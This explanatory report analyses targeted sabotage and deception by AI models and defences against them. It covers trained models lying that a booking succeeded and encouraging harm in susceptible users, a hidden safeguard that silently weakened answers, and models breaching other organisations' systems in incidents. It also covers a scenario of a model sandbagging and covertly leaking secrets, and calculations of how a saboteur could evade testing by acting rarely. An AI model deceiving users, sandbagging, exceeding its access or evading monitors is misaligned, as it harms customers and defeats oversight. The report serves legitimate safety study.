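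When only 2% of users were susceptible, a model still learned in training to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It learned this even though telling the two groups apart could improve its results only slightly. In a simplified case where 2% of users want encouragement and the rest want sensible advice, a chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice already pleases 98% of them, so distinguishing the groups can add at most two percentage points.

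Williams and colleagues got the same result when the background no longer described these users as gullible, so the model's behavior didn't depend on an obvious label. Any clue that reliably goes with a certain kind of feedback could probably serve the same purpose.

Standard tests didn't detect the harmful advice. The model scored about the same as before training on tests of toxicity and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. General-purpose tests contain few of the prompts that trigger such narrow behavior. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

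In another set of conversations, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to falsely say the booking had worked. When the researchers filtered the most harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The model didn't target particular users for deception, since every user gave feedback that rewarded it.

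It is unclear whether any of this was deliberate in the sense that the definition of targeted sabotage requires. The developers hadn't asked for it. The model usually wrote in its reasoning that the harmful advice was for the user's own good, but this is only weak evidence of why it gave the advice.

The study was a simulation with a 2024 model, and the prompt included clues about each user's character that a real chatbot might not have. Williams and colleagues didn't test the training on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They also found that harmful behavior emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

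The same kind of training could in principle lead a model to work more carefully for some companies than for others. If engineers at electricity networks usually approved a coding agent's fixes without checking them, while engineers at banks usually tested them first, an agent trained on those approvals could learn to be careful only for banks.

### What developers check for now

AI developers have begun to treat sabotage of particular customers as a risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, considers whether a misaligned model might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments. These risks became relevant because the public release would let such organizations use the model. Anthropic judged the overall risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models to be very low, though higher than for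 its models before Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April.

By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company said it had become less certain after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found no sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and no long-running deception. It found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and that it did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

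This is reassuring about how the model behaves with Anthropic's own staff. But a model that sabotaged only rival developers or governments could behave well at Anthropic, so monitoring there is a poor way to detect such sabotage. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without being detected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

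### How Anthropic secretly weakened Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of deliberately worse work came from a company's policy rather than from a model acting on its own. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the restricted Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, which use separate AI systems called classifiers to look for requests on certain subjects.

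Anthropic's announcement described safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train another model on its answers. When a classifier detected one of these subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would get a notice.

The announcement left out another safeguard, which appeared only in Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, quotes the original section in full. This safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced ("frontier") language models, such as building the systems that train a model or designing specialized AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective at them without telling the user.

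The section listed three possible methods: Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, steer the model's activations as researchers do in experiments, or use a small set of extra trained weights. The safeguard was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The section included no estimate of how much worse the answers would be.

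The effect on a few customers could have been large even though the average was low. If 0.1% of organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, 30% of their answers would have been weakened. The real share was probably lower, because companies that develop models are likely to be heavy users.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It then revised the system card on June 11.

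| | Original safeguard | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | A weakened Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Does the user get a notice? | No | Yes |
| Requests through the programming interface | Weakened answer | Blocked with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No separate estimate, but Anthropic warned of more false positives |

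Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized for it.

The safeguard partly fits the definition of targeted sabotage. Anthropic intended the model to do worse work on some requests, and users couldn't tell when it did. But the classifier selected those requests by subject rather than by customer, and Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though not prominently. Selecting by subject still tends to single out certain customers, since few organizations other than AI companies and research groups ask for help training a frontier model.

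The case is weak evidence of what a model would choose to do. A separate classifier picked out the requests and Anthropic had already decided how to handle them, so the model didn't have to recognize the customer or decide to hold back.

### Why hide a safeguard?

Anthropic limited this work partly because its ban on using Claude to build competing models, already in its terms of service, did little to stop people willing to ignore it. The company also worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong protections. After the reversal, it cited national security as a reason for keeping the visible version of the limits. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips.

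Anthropic hid the safeguard because each visible warning shows a user which wording triggers the classifier, and the user can then keep rewording a request until the warning disappears. To resist this, a visible classifier has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives.

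The essay on silent safeguards takes this argument seriously but asks why Anthropic didn't also hide its cybersecurity safeguards, since evading those seems more dangerous. A reader of the essay doubted that secrecy would work against a government, which could learn to recognize weakened answers by studying the model for a few hours. Another reader replied that this might be hard for people who had never seen the model's full ability in AI research, but neither reader had tested it.

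The objections to secrecy were mostly about trust. When a visible safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user can complain and the company can correct the classifier, but users can't report a mistake they don't know about. The company could also widen a hidden safeguard over time, and customers might notice only that the model seemed to be getting worse. According to the essay, AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

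Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, largely accepts Anthropic's reasons for the restriction but considers the secrecy a serious mistake. If only 0.03% of requests get weakened answers but people worry about 3%, they worry about a hundred times as many requests as are affected. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible safeguard even if it affected ten times as many requests, because those users would at least know they were getting help from Opus 4.8.

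Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who helped found the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while blocking others from doing the same, which would increase Anthropic's power without slowing AI progress. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. He also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is misaligned by definition.

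Anthropic's own rules for the model support part of that complaint. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, tells it to make clear when it isn't helping fully, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Anthropic had trained the model to follow this standard, then added a system that violated it.

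The visible safeguards have drawbacks too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that just after release, asking "What is protein?" switched the user to Opus 4.8. The switch was annoying, but the notice made the mistake obvious, and the same question soon got a normal answer.

### Would a customer have noticed?

A customer would probably have struggled to detect the hidden safeguard from the quality of the answers. One user was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when he got a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. He said he wouldn't have known without the notice, because the work was still good.

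Anthropic's test results suggest this is a general problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, even though its safeguards switched it to Opus 4.8 partway through about a fifth of its attempts.

Suppose a hidden safeguard lowered a customer's success rate from 88.0% to 82.7%. The customer would need about 700 comparable tasks with the safeguard on and 700 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. Customers couldn't turn off Anthropic's hidden methods, so they couldn't make this comparison. Those methods may have reduced performance by more or less than in this example, but an occasional weak answer would look like any other mistake.

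People can also suspect sabotage where there is none. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that changes to Claude Code made it perform worse. Those changes were an innocent explanation for bad results, but after June developers could also suspect sabotage. If her agent's repair failed, Holroyd couldn't tell from that one failure whether the model had misunderstood the task, lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

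### Who else could do this?

Forethought argues that other companies could use hidden changes like these for other purposes. A model could favor a certain company when a classifier detected a relevant question, or give less honest answers on a sensitive subject. The changes could apply to a political party's supporters or to one person. A company could switch them on and off quickly without retraining the model. Governments might pressure it to use them, as they have pressured social media companies over what people post.

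The Fable 5 case supports the technical part of this argument, since Anthropic built and released such a system. Targeting a named customer could be even simpler, because the provider could identify the customer by account instead of having to recognize them from text with high precision. There is no evidence in this case that Anthropic or anyone else has used the method against a named customer.

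A developer could also build a hidden difference in behavior into the model itself. In experiments, researchers have trained models to favor a chosen side only under narrow conditions.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for such behavior without knowing what triggers it. The researchers train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the two models' activations differ most. Prompts related to the trigger tend to stand out, even if none of them contains the exact trigger.

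Customers of commercial services usually couldn't use this method, because it needs the suspect model's activations. It could also miss a safeguard like Fable 5's. If a separate classifier changes the prompt or steers the model only while it answers certain requests, an auditor who examines the model alone will find nothing wrong with it.

Forethought therefore recommends that companies promise not to make undisclosed changes based on the request or the user, and that they apply their published standards to the whole system as well as the model. Employees who found a violation would then have clear grounds to report it. Forethought admits that such promises offer fairly weak protection and wants outside inspectors to eventually check them. Until then, customers would depend largely on employees to reveal hidden changes.

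## How reliable must recognition be for targeted sabotage or deception?

A company that wants to give one customer worse answers can look up the customer's account, but a model acting on its own has to recognize its target from the prompt alone. How accurate that recognition must be depends mostly on how rare the target is.

Suppose that one session in 10,000 takes place at a sensitive organization, and that a model recognizes 90% of those sessions. Its precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, is:

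precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With a false positive rate of 5%, this gives:

precision = (0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

The table shows what would happen in a million sessions, 100 of them sensitive.

| False positive rate | Sensitive sessions flagged | Other sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
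| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The hypothetical classifier described near the start had the same 5% false positive rate, but its precision was 64% because a tenth of the sessions it classified came from electricity companies.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and some products have a very different mix of users. If half the sessions in a specialist tool were at electricity networks, a model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 95%. On a classified government network, a model that treated every session as sensitive would nearly always be right. Some customers also have their own version of a model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses Claude Gov, a version for government customers. Hidden misbehavior in such a model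 wouldn't need to depend on recognition.

### Why an AUROC of 0.89 isn't enough

Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89. A classifier for sensitive organizations with the same AUROC might be very useful to a saboteur or useless, because AUROC summarizes performance across all cut-offs, whereas a saboteur could use only the strictest ones.

A classifier that looks for organizations' names might find one in 78% of sensitive sessions and score those above all other sessions, but only guess about the remaining 22%. Its AUROC would be 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89. A classifier that looks for engineering jargon might score every sensitive session above 89% of the other sessions but below the remaining 11%, which contain even more jargon. Its AUROC would also be 0.89.

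The name classifier can find 78% of the sensitive sessions with no false alarms. The jargon classifier can't flag even one sensitive session without also flagging at least 11% of the others, so its precision is at most about 0.1%.

Most real classifiers would fall in between. If the scores for sensitive and other sessions followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean a recall of about 54% at a false positive rate of 5%, but only about 2% at a rate of 0.01%. If one session in 10,000 were sensitive, precision at the 0.01% rate would also be about 2%.

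### How clues add up

A model can combine several weak clues. The easiest way to calculate the effect is with odds, which here start at 1 to 9,999. Each clue changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (how often the clue appears at the target ÷ how often it appears elsewhere)

If the clues are independent and each is ten times as common at the target, the probability rises quickly.

| Clues found | Odds | Probability that this is the target |
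|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 to 9,999 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 9,999 | 50% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 9,999 | 91% |

Tessa Holroyd's session might contain five such clues: folders named after substations, an "MPAN" column, a handover to the night shift, a mention of the control room and a script that imports meter data. These clues are not independent, because a company that sells software to electricity networks could easily have most of them too. Once a model has seen the substation names, the MPAN column adds little evidence. If the first clue multiplied the odds by ten and each of the others only doubled them, all five would raise the probability to only 1.6%.

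Similarities between organizations also limit how sure a model can be of where it is deployed. Suppose that for every session at an electricity network, there were four at software suppliers with the same clues. However many of those clues the model found, the probability that it was at a network could not exceed 20%.

Recognition also depends on the clues appearing in the session. Suppose each one appears in 60% of the target's sessions and 6% of others. Even if the clues were independent, all five would appear together in only 8% of the target's sessions. With one missing, the probability that the session is the target's would fall from 91% to 30%, because the absence of an expected clue is evidence against it. A recall of 8% may still be enough for a saboteur who needs to succeed only once, since a large company might use a coding agent hundreds of times a week.

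One explicit name can be as strong evidence as all five clues together. If an email address at Wexmoor Grid's domain appeared in 90% of the company's sessions and one in 100,000 other sessions, finding it would raise the probability that a session is the company's from 0.01% to 90%. The company's name in ordinary text would be less reliable, since customers might mention it when asking a chatbot for help with a complaint about a power cut.

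An agent could also start with a clue that is easy to check and look for stronger evidence only if it found that clue. Investigators often search for rare events this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet when it shouldn't have. A first scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as serious. A coding agent that suspected it was at an electricity network could similarly open a few more files to check, though the operator's logs might show that it had opened files it didn't need.

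### What a mistake would cost

The precision a saboteur needs depends on what it gains from hitting the right target and what it loses by hitting the wrong one. If those amounts are G and L, and p is the probability that it has the right target, sabotage is worthwhile when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

A saboteur needs to be more than 90% sure it has identified its target if a mistake would set it back nine times as much as a success would help it. The threshold drops to 10% if a mistake would set it back only a ninth as much as a success would help.

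A saboteur's main risk is probably getting caught. Suppose each sabotaged session has a 1% chance of being discovered. In the million-session example with a false positive rate of 0.01%, a model that sabotaged every session it flagged would sabotage 190, and the chance of at least one discovery would be 85%. If it made no false identifications, it would sabotage 90 sessions, and the chance would still be 60%. Sabotaging only five would reduce the chance to 5%. A careful saboteur might therefore gain more from acting rarely than from improving its precision.

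None of this applies to accidental differences. If the word "Tibet" does make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code, the effect doesn't depend on how confidently the model identifies the customer or whether it accounts for the consequences of a mistake.

### A person, an organization or a beginner

No study has established how precise a saboteur would need to be for different kinds of target. The table gives rough figures based on invented base rates and costs, again with 90% recall.

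| Target | Assumed share of sessions | Precision needed | Highest acceptable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| One named organization | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any electricity network | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Any user who can't check the work | 1 in 2 | 75% | 3 in 10 |

A saboteur targeting Holroyd gains nothing by harming a stranger, so they would need to know how often the model mistakes other people for her. Desai and colleagues measured how often the model's answers were right across many authors, so Claude Fable 5.2's precision of 87% when it named authors with at least 25% confidence isn't comparable to the 90% in the table. The rate of such mistakes may be tiny for an obscure engineer and much higher for someone like Scott Alexander, whom Opus 4.7 sometimes named on little evidence.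 Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million sessions by other people without a single mistake. Holroyd's email address would identify her far more reliably.

An address or a system prompt could probably identify an organization precisely enough too. There is much less evidence that a model could identify one when the name is missing. GPT-4o-mini's score of 67% on masked earnings calls doesn't show how often it would mistake other companies for one particular target. Some mistakes would matter less when the target is an organization than when it is a person. If a model mistook a contractor repairing Wexmoor's software for a Wexmoor employee, its sabotage would still affect Wexmoor.

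A saboteur who wanted to harm any electricity network could accept more mistakes, because faulty code written for a maker of electricity meters might end up in a network anyway. That is why the threshold in the table is only 50%. Nobody seems to have measured how well models recognize this kind of setting from ordinary work.

Deception based on a user's apparent expertise would need the least accurate recognition. If Holroyd's agent falsely told her that the tests had passed, she could run them again, while a manager who had never programmed would probably believe it. Many users can't check a model's work, so even a classifier that mistook 30% of the experts for beginners could reach 75% precision. An expert who caught the lie might report it, so the required precision in the table is still above 50%.

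Models can already make rough guesses about people from what they write. GPT-4 correctly inferred education from Reddit comments 68% of the time, and a user who asks a coding agent what a unit test is reveals more about their expertise than a guess about their education could. Williams and colleagues' simulations showed that training can lead a model to target susceptible users, but their prompts described each user's character, so they don't show how well a model could identify such users from messages alone.

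### Is the control room real?

Even if a model correctly recognizes that its setting looks like a control room, it might be in a test. Developers build imitations of sensitive workplaces to check whether their models would misbehave there, so some kinds of sensitive workplace may appear more often in tests than in real use.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that its prompt describes an electricity network, and half of the sessions that fit that description are tests. The chance that it is working for a real network is then only 45%. Even if it were certain about the description, it would need evidence nine times as common in real sessions as in tests to be 90% sure that the session was real.

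Such evidence can be hard to find. Even the best model in Souly and colleagues' study did only slightly better than chance when the simulated sessions used tasks from real work. Models also tended to treat a sensitive setting as a sign of a test, so a cautious saboteur might hold back even in the deployment it was looking for. Developers can make such caution more likely by running more tests that closely resemble real sensitive work.

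But doubt doesn't always stop a model. In all four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, Claude was connected to the internet, and it gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions.

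The models were trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. These incidents are therefore poor evidence of how a model trying to hide sabotage would behave, since it would have more reason to worry about being tested. The incidents do show that a model can damage real systems without being confident about where it is. A model that mistakes a real system for a test could be more dangerous, because it might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

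### Leaking secrets from a government

*Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (Hubinger, 2024) describes how a model might target a government. The post, which an Anthropic researcher wrote in a personal capacity, considers future models that are roughly as capable as people and far more capable than those of 2024.

In the scenario, a fictional AI developer called MAGMA supplies the US government with virtual coworkers. MAGMA doesn't monitor them because the work is too secret. Employees have to approve everything the model does, and their instructions forbid them to give it top-secret information. The model has acquired a goal of helping China at the expense of the United States, without MAGMA's knowledge. It believes China is more likely to build models with similar goals and give them power.

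The model deliberately does poor work on tasks where secret information might help, and tells an employee that it can't do better without that information. Once the employee provides it, the model hides it in an ordinary-looking message to another employee's copy of the model, which has internet access. That copy posts the information somewhere obscure, where a copy outside the government finds it and passes it to a model working for the Chinese government.

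According to Hubinger, this would require a model to understand its situation, make a good plan, have its copies follow the plan consistently, and avoid arousing suspicion. Recognition matters throughout because each copy has to work out which part of the plan it can carry out. If four copies each had an independent 90% chance of recognizing their role, all four would do so 66% of the time. With a 50% chance each, all four would do so 6% of the time.

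However, the copies might be able to try again after a failure. Hubinger points out that if the model sometimes got caught asking for classified information, the government could dismiss the request as an ordinary mistake. The model could then succeed with much less precision than if one suspicious request led to an investigation.

To test for these capabilities, Hubinger proposes a war game set inside an AI developer. One copy of the model would devise a strategy for getting a misaligned model released and write a single set of instructions for all the other copies. Each copy would then have to work out which job it had and what the plan required, and could consult the others only if it found a secret way to do so. This would test whether a model can use what it recognizes, not just whether it can name an employer in a quiz. Hubinger presents the game as the hardest test imaginable and doesn't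 expect anyone to be able to build it soon.

For some targets, recognizing the organization may be the easiest part of targeted sabotage or deception. A virtual coworker in a government office could have the department's name in its system prompt, but persuading an employee to hand over secrets and coordinating several copies of the model would still be difficult.

### Other developers and governments in Anthropic's risk reports

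Anthropic has treated sabotage as a serious risk for more than a year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk very low but "not fully negligible" that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

The February 2026 report lists eight ways this could happen. Six mostly concern Anthropic's own research and systems, and the other two are sabotage of research at other well-resourced AI developers and of decisions in major governments. Anthropic expected both kinds of organization to use Claude Opus 4.6, but it knew less about how they would use it than about its own use. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

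The February report concentrates on sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by half or more. A model that secretly dropped some of Wexmoor's meter readings would probably fall far below that threshold, so a low rating in these reports gives little information about how likely ordinary customers are to receive sabotaged work.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from very low to low by August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month also separates pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that pervasive misalignment occurs across a wide range of inputs, so developers would expect to see it during training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment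 occurs only in conditions narrow enough that developers could miss it. A model that sabotaged only electricity networks would be an example.

Random testing is a poor way to find sabotage aimed at a narrow target. If a model misbehaved in one session in 10,000, a thousand randomly chosen sessions would have only about a 10% chance of including an example. Testers would need about 30,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95%. If poor recognition made the model misbehave in 5% of other sessions too, the first thousand would include about 50 examples. So a model would need to recognize its target reliably to avoid detection in testing as well as to hit the target.

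Testers can detect targeted sabotage or deception much better if they guess the conditions that trigger it, but they may have no reason to try those conditions. In an account of the AI researcher Owain Evans's work, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes models that pass standard safety tests despite having hidden triggers that the testers don't know to look for.

Anthropic concluded in August that severe but undiscovered context-dependent misalignment would cause little expected harm. It also considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely than harm from its own use of the models, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In its report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

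These limitations matter most for targets outside the company, which Anthropic's internal monitoring doesn't cover. If the customer's work were as secret as in Hubinger's scenario, Anthropic might not be able to monitor it at all.

Mowshowitz agrees that the expected harm is probably low for now, but thinks Anthropic's arguments rest mostly on its past experience. The review also questions why context-dependent misalignment should be much less worrying than pervasive misalignment, since the context could be that the model is confident it isn't in training or a test.

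Outsiders have had only limited opportunity to check the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

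### Does recognition matter without a motive?

A model that can recognize an electricity network is a threat only if it or someone controlling it would try to harm one. Recognition also helps a model do its work well. If Holroyd's agent can tell that the meter import feeds the control room, it can warn her before restarting anything.

The available evidence somewhat supports the view that current models lack the motive. In February, Anthropic said it did not believe that Opus 4.6 had coherent dangerous goals that would raise the risk of sabotage. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude kept working on its assigned exercises and never tried to coordinate with other agents. The best-known cases of models doing worse work for certain customers, involving DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Fable 5, can also be explained without hostility toward those customers.

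Developers can't measure a model's motives directly, and those motives may depend on the situation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. These results make it hard to argue that a model that usually behaves well would never sabotage anything, but the experiments were contrived and high-stakes, so they don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that short tests may miss behavior that appears only when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or repeated interactions.

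The February report also covers models that pursue dangerous goals only in some situations and models that make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high, so it doesn't assume a lasting motive either.

A person could supply the motive instead. Someone who tampered with a model's training could try to make it write faulty code whenever an address at Wexmoor's domain appeared in the prompt. The model would not need its own reason to target electricity networks or the ability to recognize them from subtle clues, because matching the address would be easy. Getting such a rule into a model unnoticed could be difficult, though, and in August Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.

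## How well can identity and setting be hidden from a model?

A model can't single out a user or company it doesn't recognize, so hiding their identity is one possible defense against targeted sabotage. There are three ways to do this, each of which blocks a different kind of inference: remove identifiers such as names and email addresses, rewrite the text in a different style, or remove the content that gives the writer away.

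| Change | What it might do to Tessa Holroyd's prompt | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Deletes her name, her email address and "Wexmoor Grid" | Stated facts | Clues, subject and style |
| Rewriting the style | Turns "keeps falling over" into "has failed repeatedly" | Recognition from wording | Stated facts, clues and subject |
| Removing revealing content | Drops the clock change and the night shift | Inference from clues, recognition from subject | The style of the remaining text |

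Most organizations start by removing identifiers, because software can find them easily. But models could still infer a lot from ChatGPT histories after researchers removed the users' statements about themselves. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Microsoft's Azure masking service on Reddit-style texts. A model's accuracy at inferring the writer's location fell from 59% to 10%, since place names are easy to find and mask. Its accuracy on education fell only from 77% to 64%, and on income it didn't fall at all. The masked texts were also hard to read, scoring 0.37 out of 1 for readability.

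### Rewriting the style

Desai and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text could stop models from naming its author. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to make the style less identifiable but keep the content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author. The table shows results averaged over the two rewrites.

| | Opus 5.5: original | Opus 5.5: rewritten | Argon: original | Argon: rewritten |
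|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Journal reviews (about 700) | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

The models lost more than 60% of their correct answers on the private reviews, but only about 10–20% on stories and papers. A rewritten paper keeps its research problem, methods and citations, and a rewritten story keeps its plot. A review's subject reveals less about its author, so the wording may provide more of the evidence. However, the private reviews came from only six people, and the drop for journal reviews was much smaller.

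Rewriting did the least to hide well-known authors. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and still identified an average of 27.5 after the rewrites. Desai and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 on the rewrites. It identified more authors than Opus 5.5 from the originals, so it would probably identify more from the rewrites too.

Some of the remaining correct answers could come from traces of style that Argon missed. But evidence suggests that models are good at removing style, even when nobody asks them to. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve or rewrite 300 personal stories. All three changed 13 measures of style in the same direction, for example by using longer words and fewer contractions. A program that compared writing style matched only 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites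 to their originals, and did little better than chance with the other two models' rewrites.

The meaning changed much less. The rewrites scored 0.84–0.90 for similarity to their originals, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. A more polished account of a father's funeral still contains details about the funeral, and a model can use them even if the writer's habits are gone.

Paraphrasing does little to hide personal attributes. When Shen and colleagues paraphrased text with a program called DIPPER, a model's accuracy at inferring eight attributes fell only from 65% to 61%.

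### Using a model to find the clues

Several recent methods use a language model to find and remove revealing content. The model tries to identify the writer or infer their attributes, then edits whatever text it relied on.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a method called AURA. A model with web search first lists the kinds of detail that could identify the writer, such as an unusual career change. Another model repeatedly infers those details from the text and rewrites it until it can infer no more or reaches a limit. AURA then masks only the passages of the original that changed. It generates several replacements for them, checks what a model can still infer from each version, and picks the most private one, or the more useful one if two are equally private.

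The researchers tested AURA on 53 interviews from Anthropic's published collection, chosen because an agent had already linked each to a particular person or small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the people again. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each person with points that person had made and counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover.

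| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier anonymizer by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows differential privacy, which adds measured randomness to limit how much the output can reveal about the original. It is the only method in the table with a mathematical guarantee, but at that setting it left the interviews unusable. AURA hid nearly everyone and lost about a quarter of the useful information.

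AURA's results depend on which model tries to identify people. For two of its three versions, Gemini 3 Flash identified nobody, but GPT-5.4-mini identified six or seven people from the same texts. Even a result of zero out of 53 is consistent with a true identification rate of about 5%. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026.

The anonymizer also has to read the original text, so a company that sends its prompts to a commercial model for anonymization shows that model what it wanted to hide. AURA worked about as well with open Qwen models, which a company could run on its own computers, but AURA's web searches could still reveal some of the details.

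Some attributes are harder to hide than others. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which finds the words a model relies on most and asks a model to explain its guess step by step, then edits those parts of the text. TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on synthetic comments from 71% to 27–28%, with a usefulness score of about 87%. With a smaller model, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location and from 51% to 17% for occupation, but only from 51% to 41% for income. Accuracy on gender fell from 79% to 53%, about what a model would get by guessing between two answers.

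Shen and colleagues' method, IntentAnony, identifies what a message is for and removes only the personal clues that purpose doesn't require. For example, if someone asks for advice about turning 50, it can remove the name of their town but has to keep their age. The method reduced a model's average accuracy at inferring personal details from 65% to 35% on one set of texts and from 61% to 41% on another, with a usefulness score of 0.92 on both. On the second set, the earlier anonymizer by Staab and colleagues reduced accuracy further, to 33%, but its usefulness score was only 0.72. The usefulness scores partly measure how many of the original words survive, so they favor light edits.

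### Can people do this themselves?

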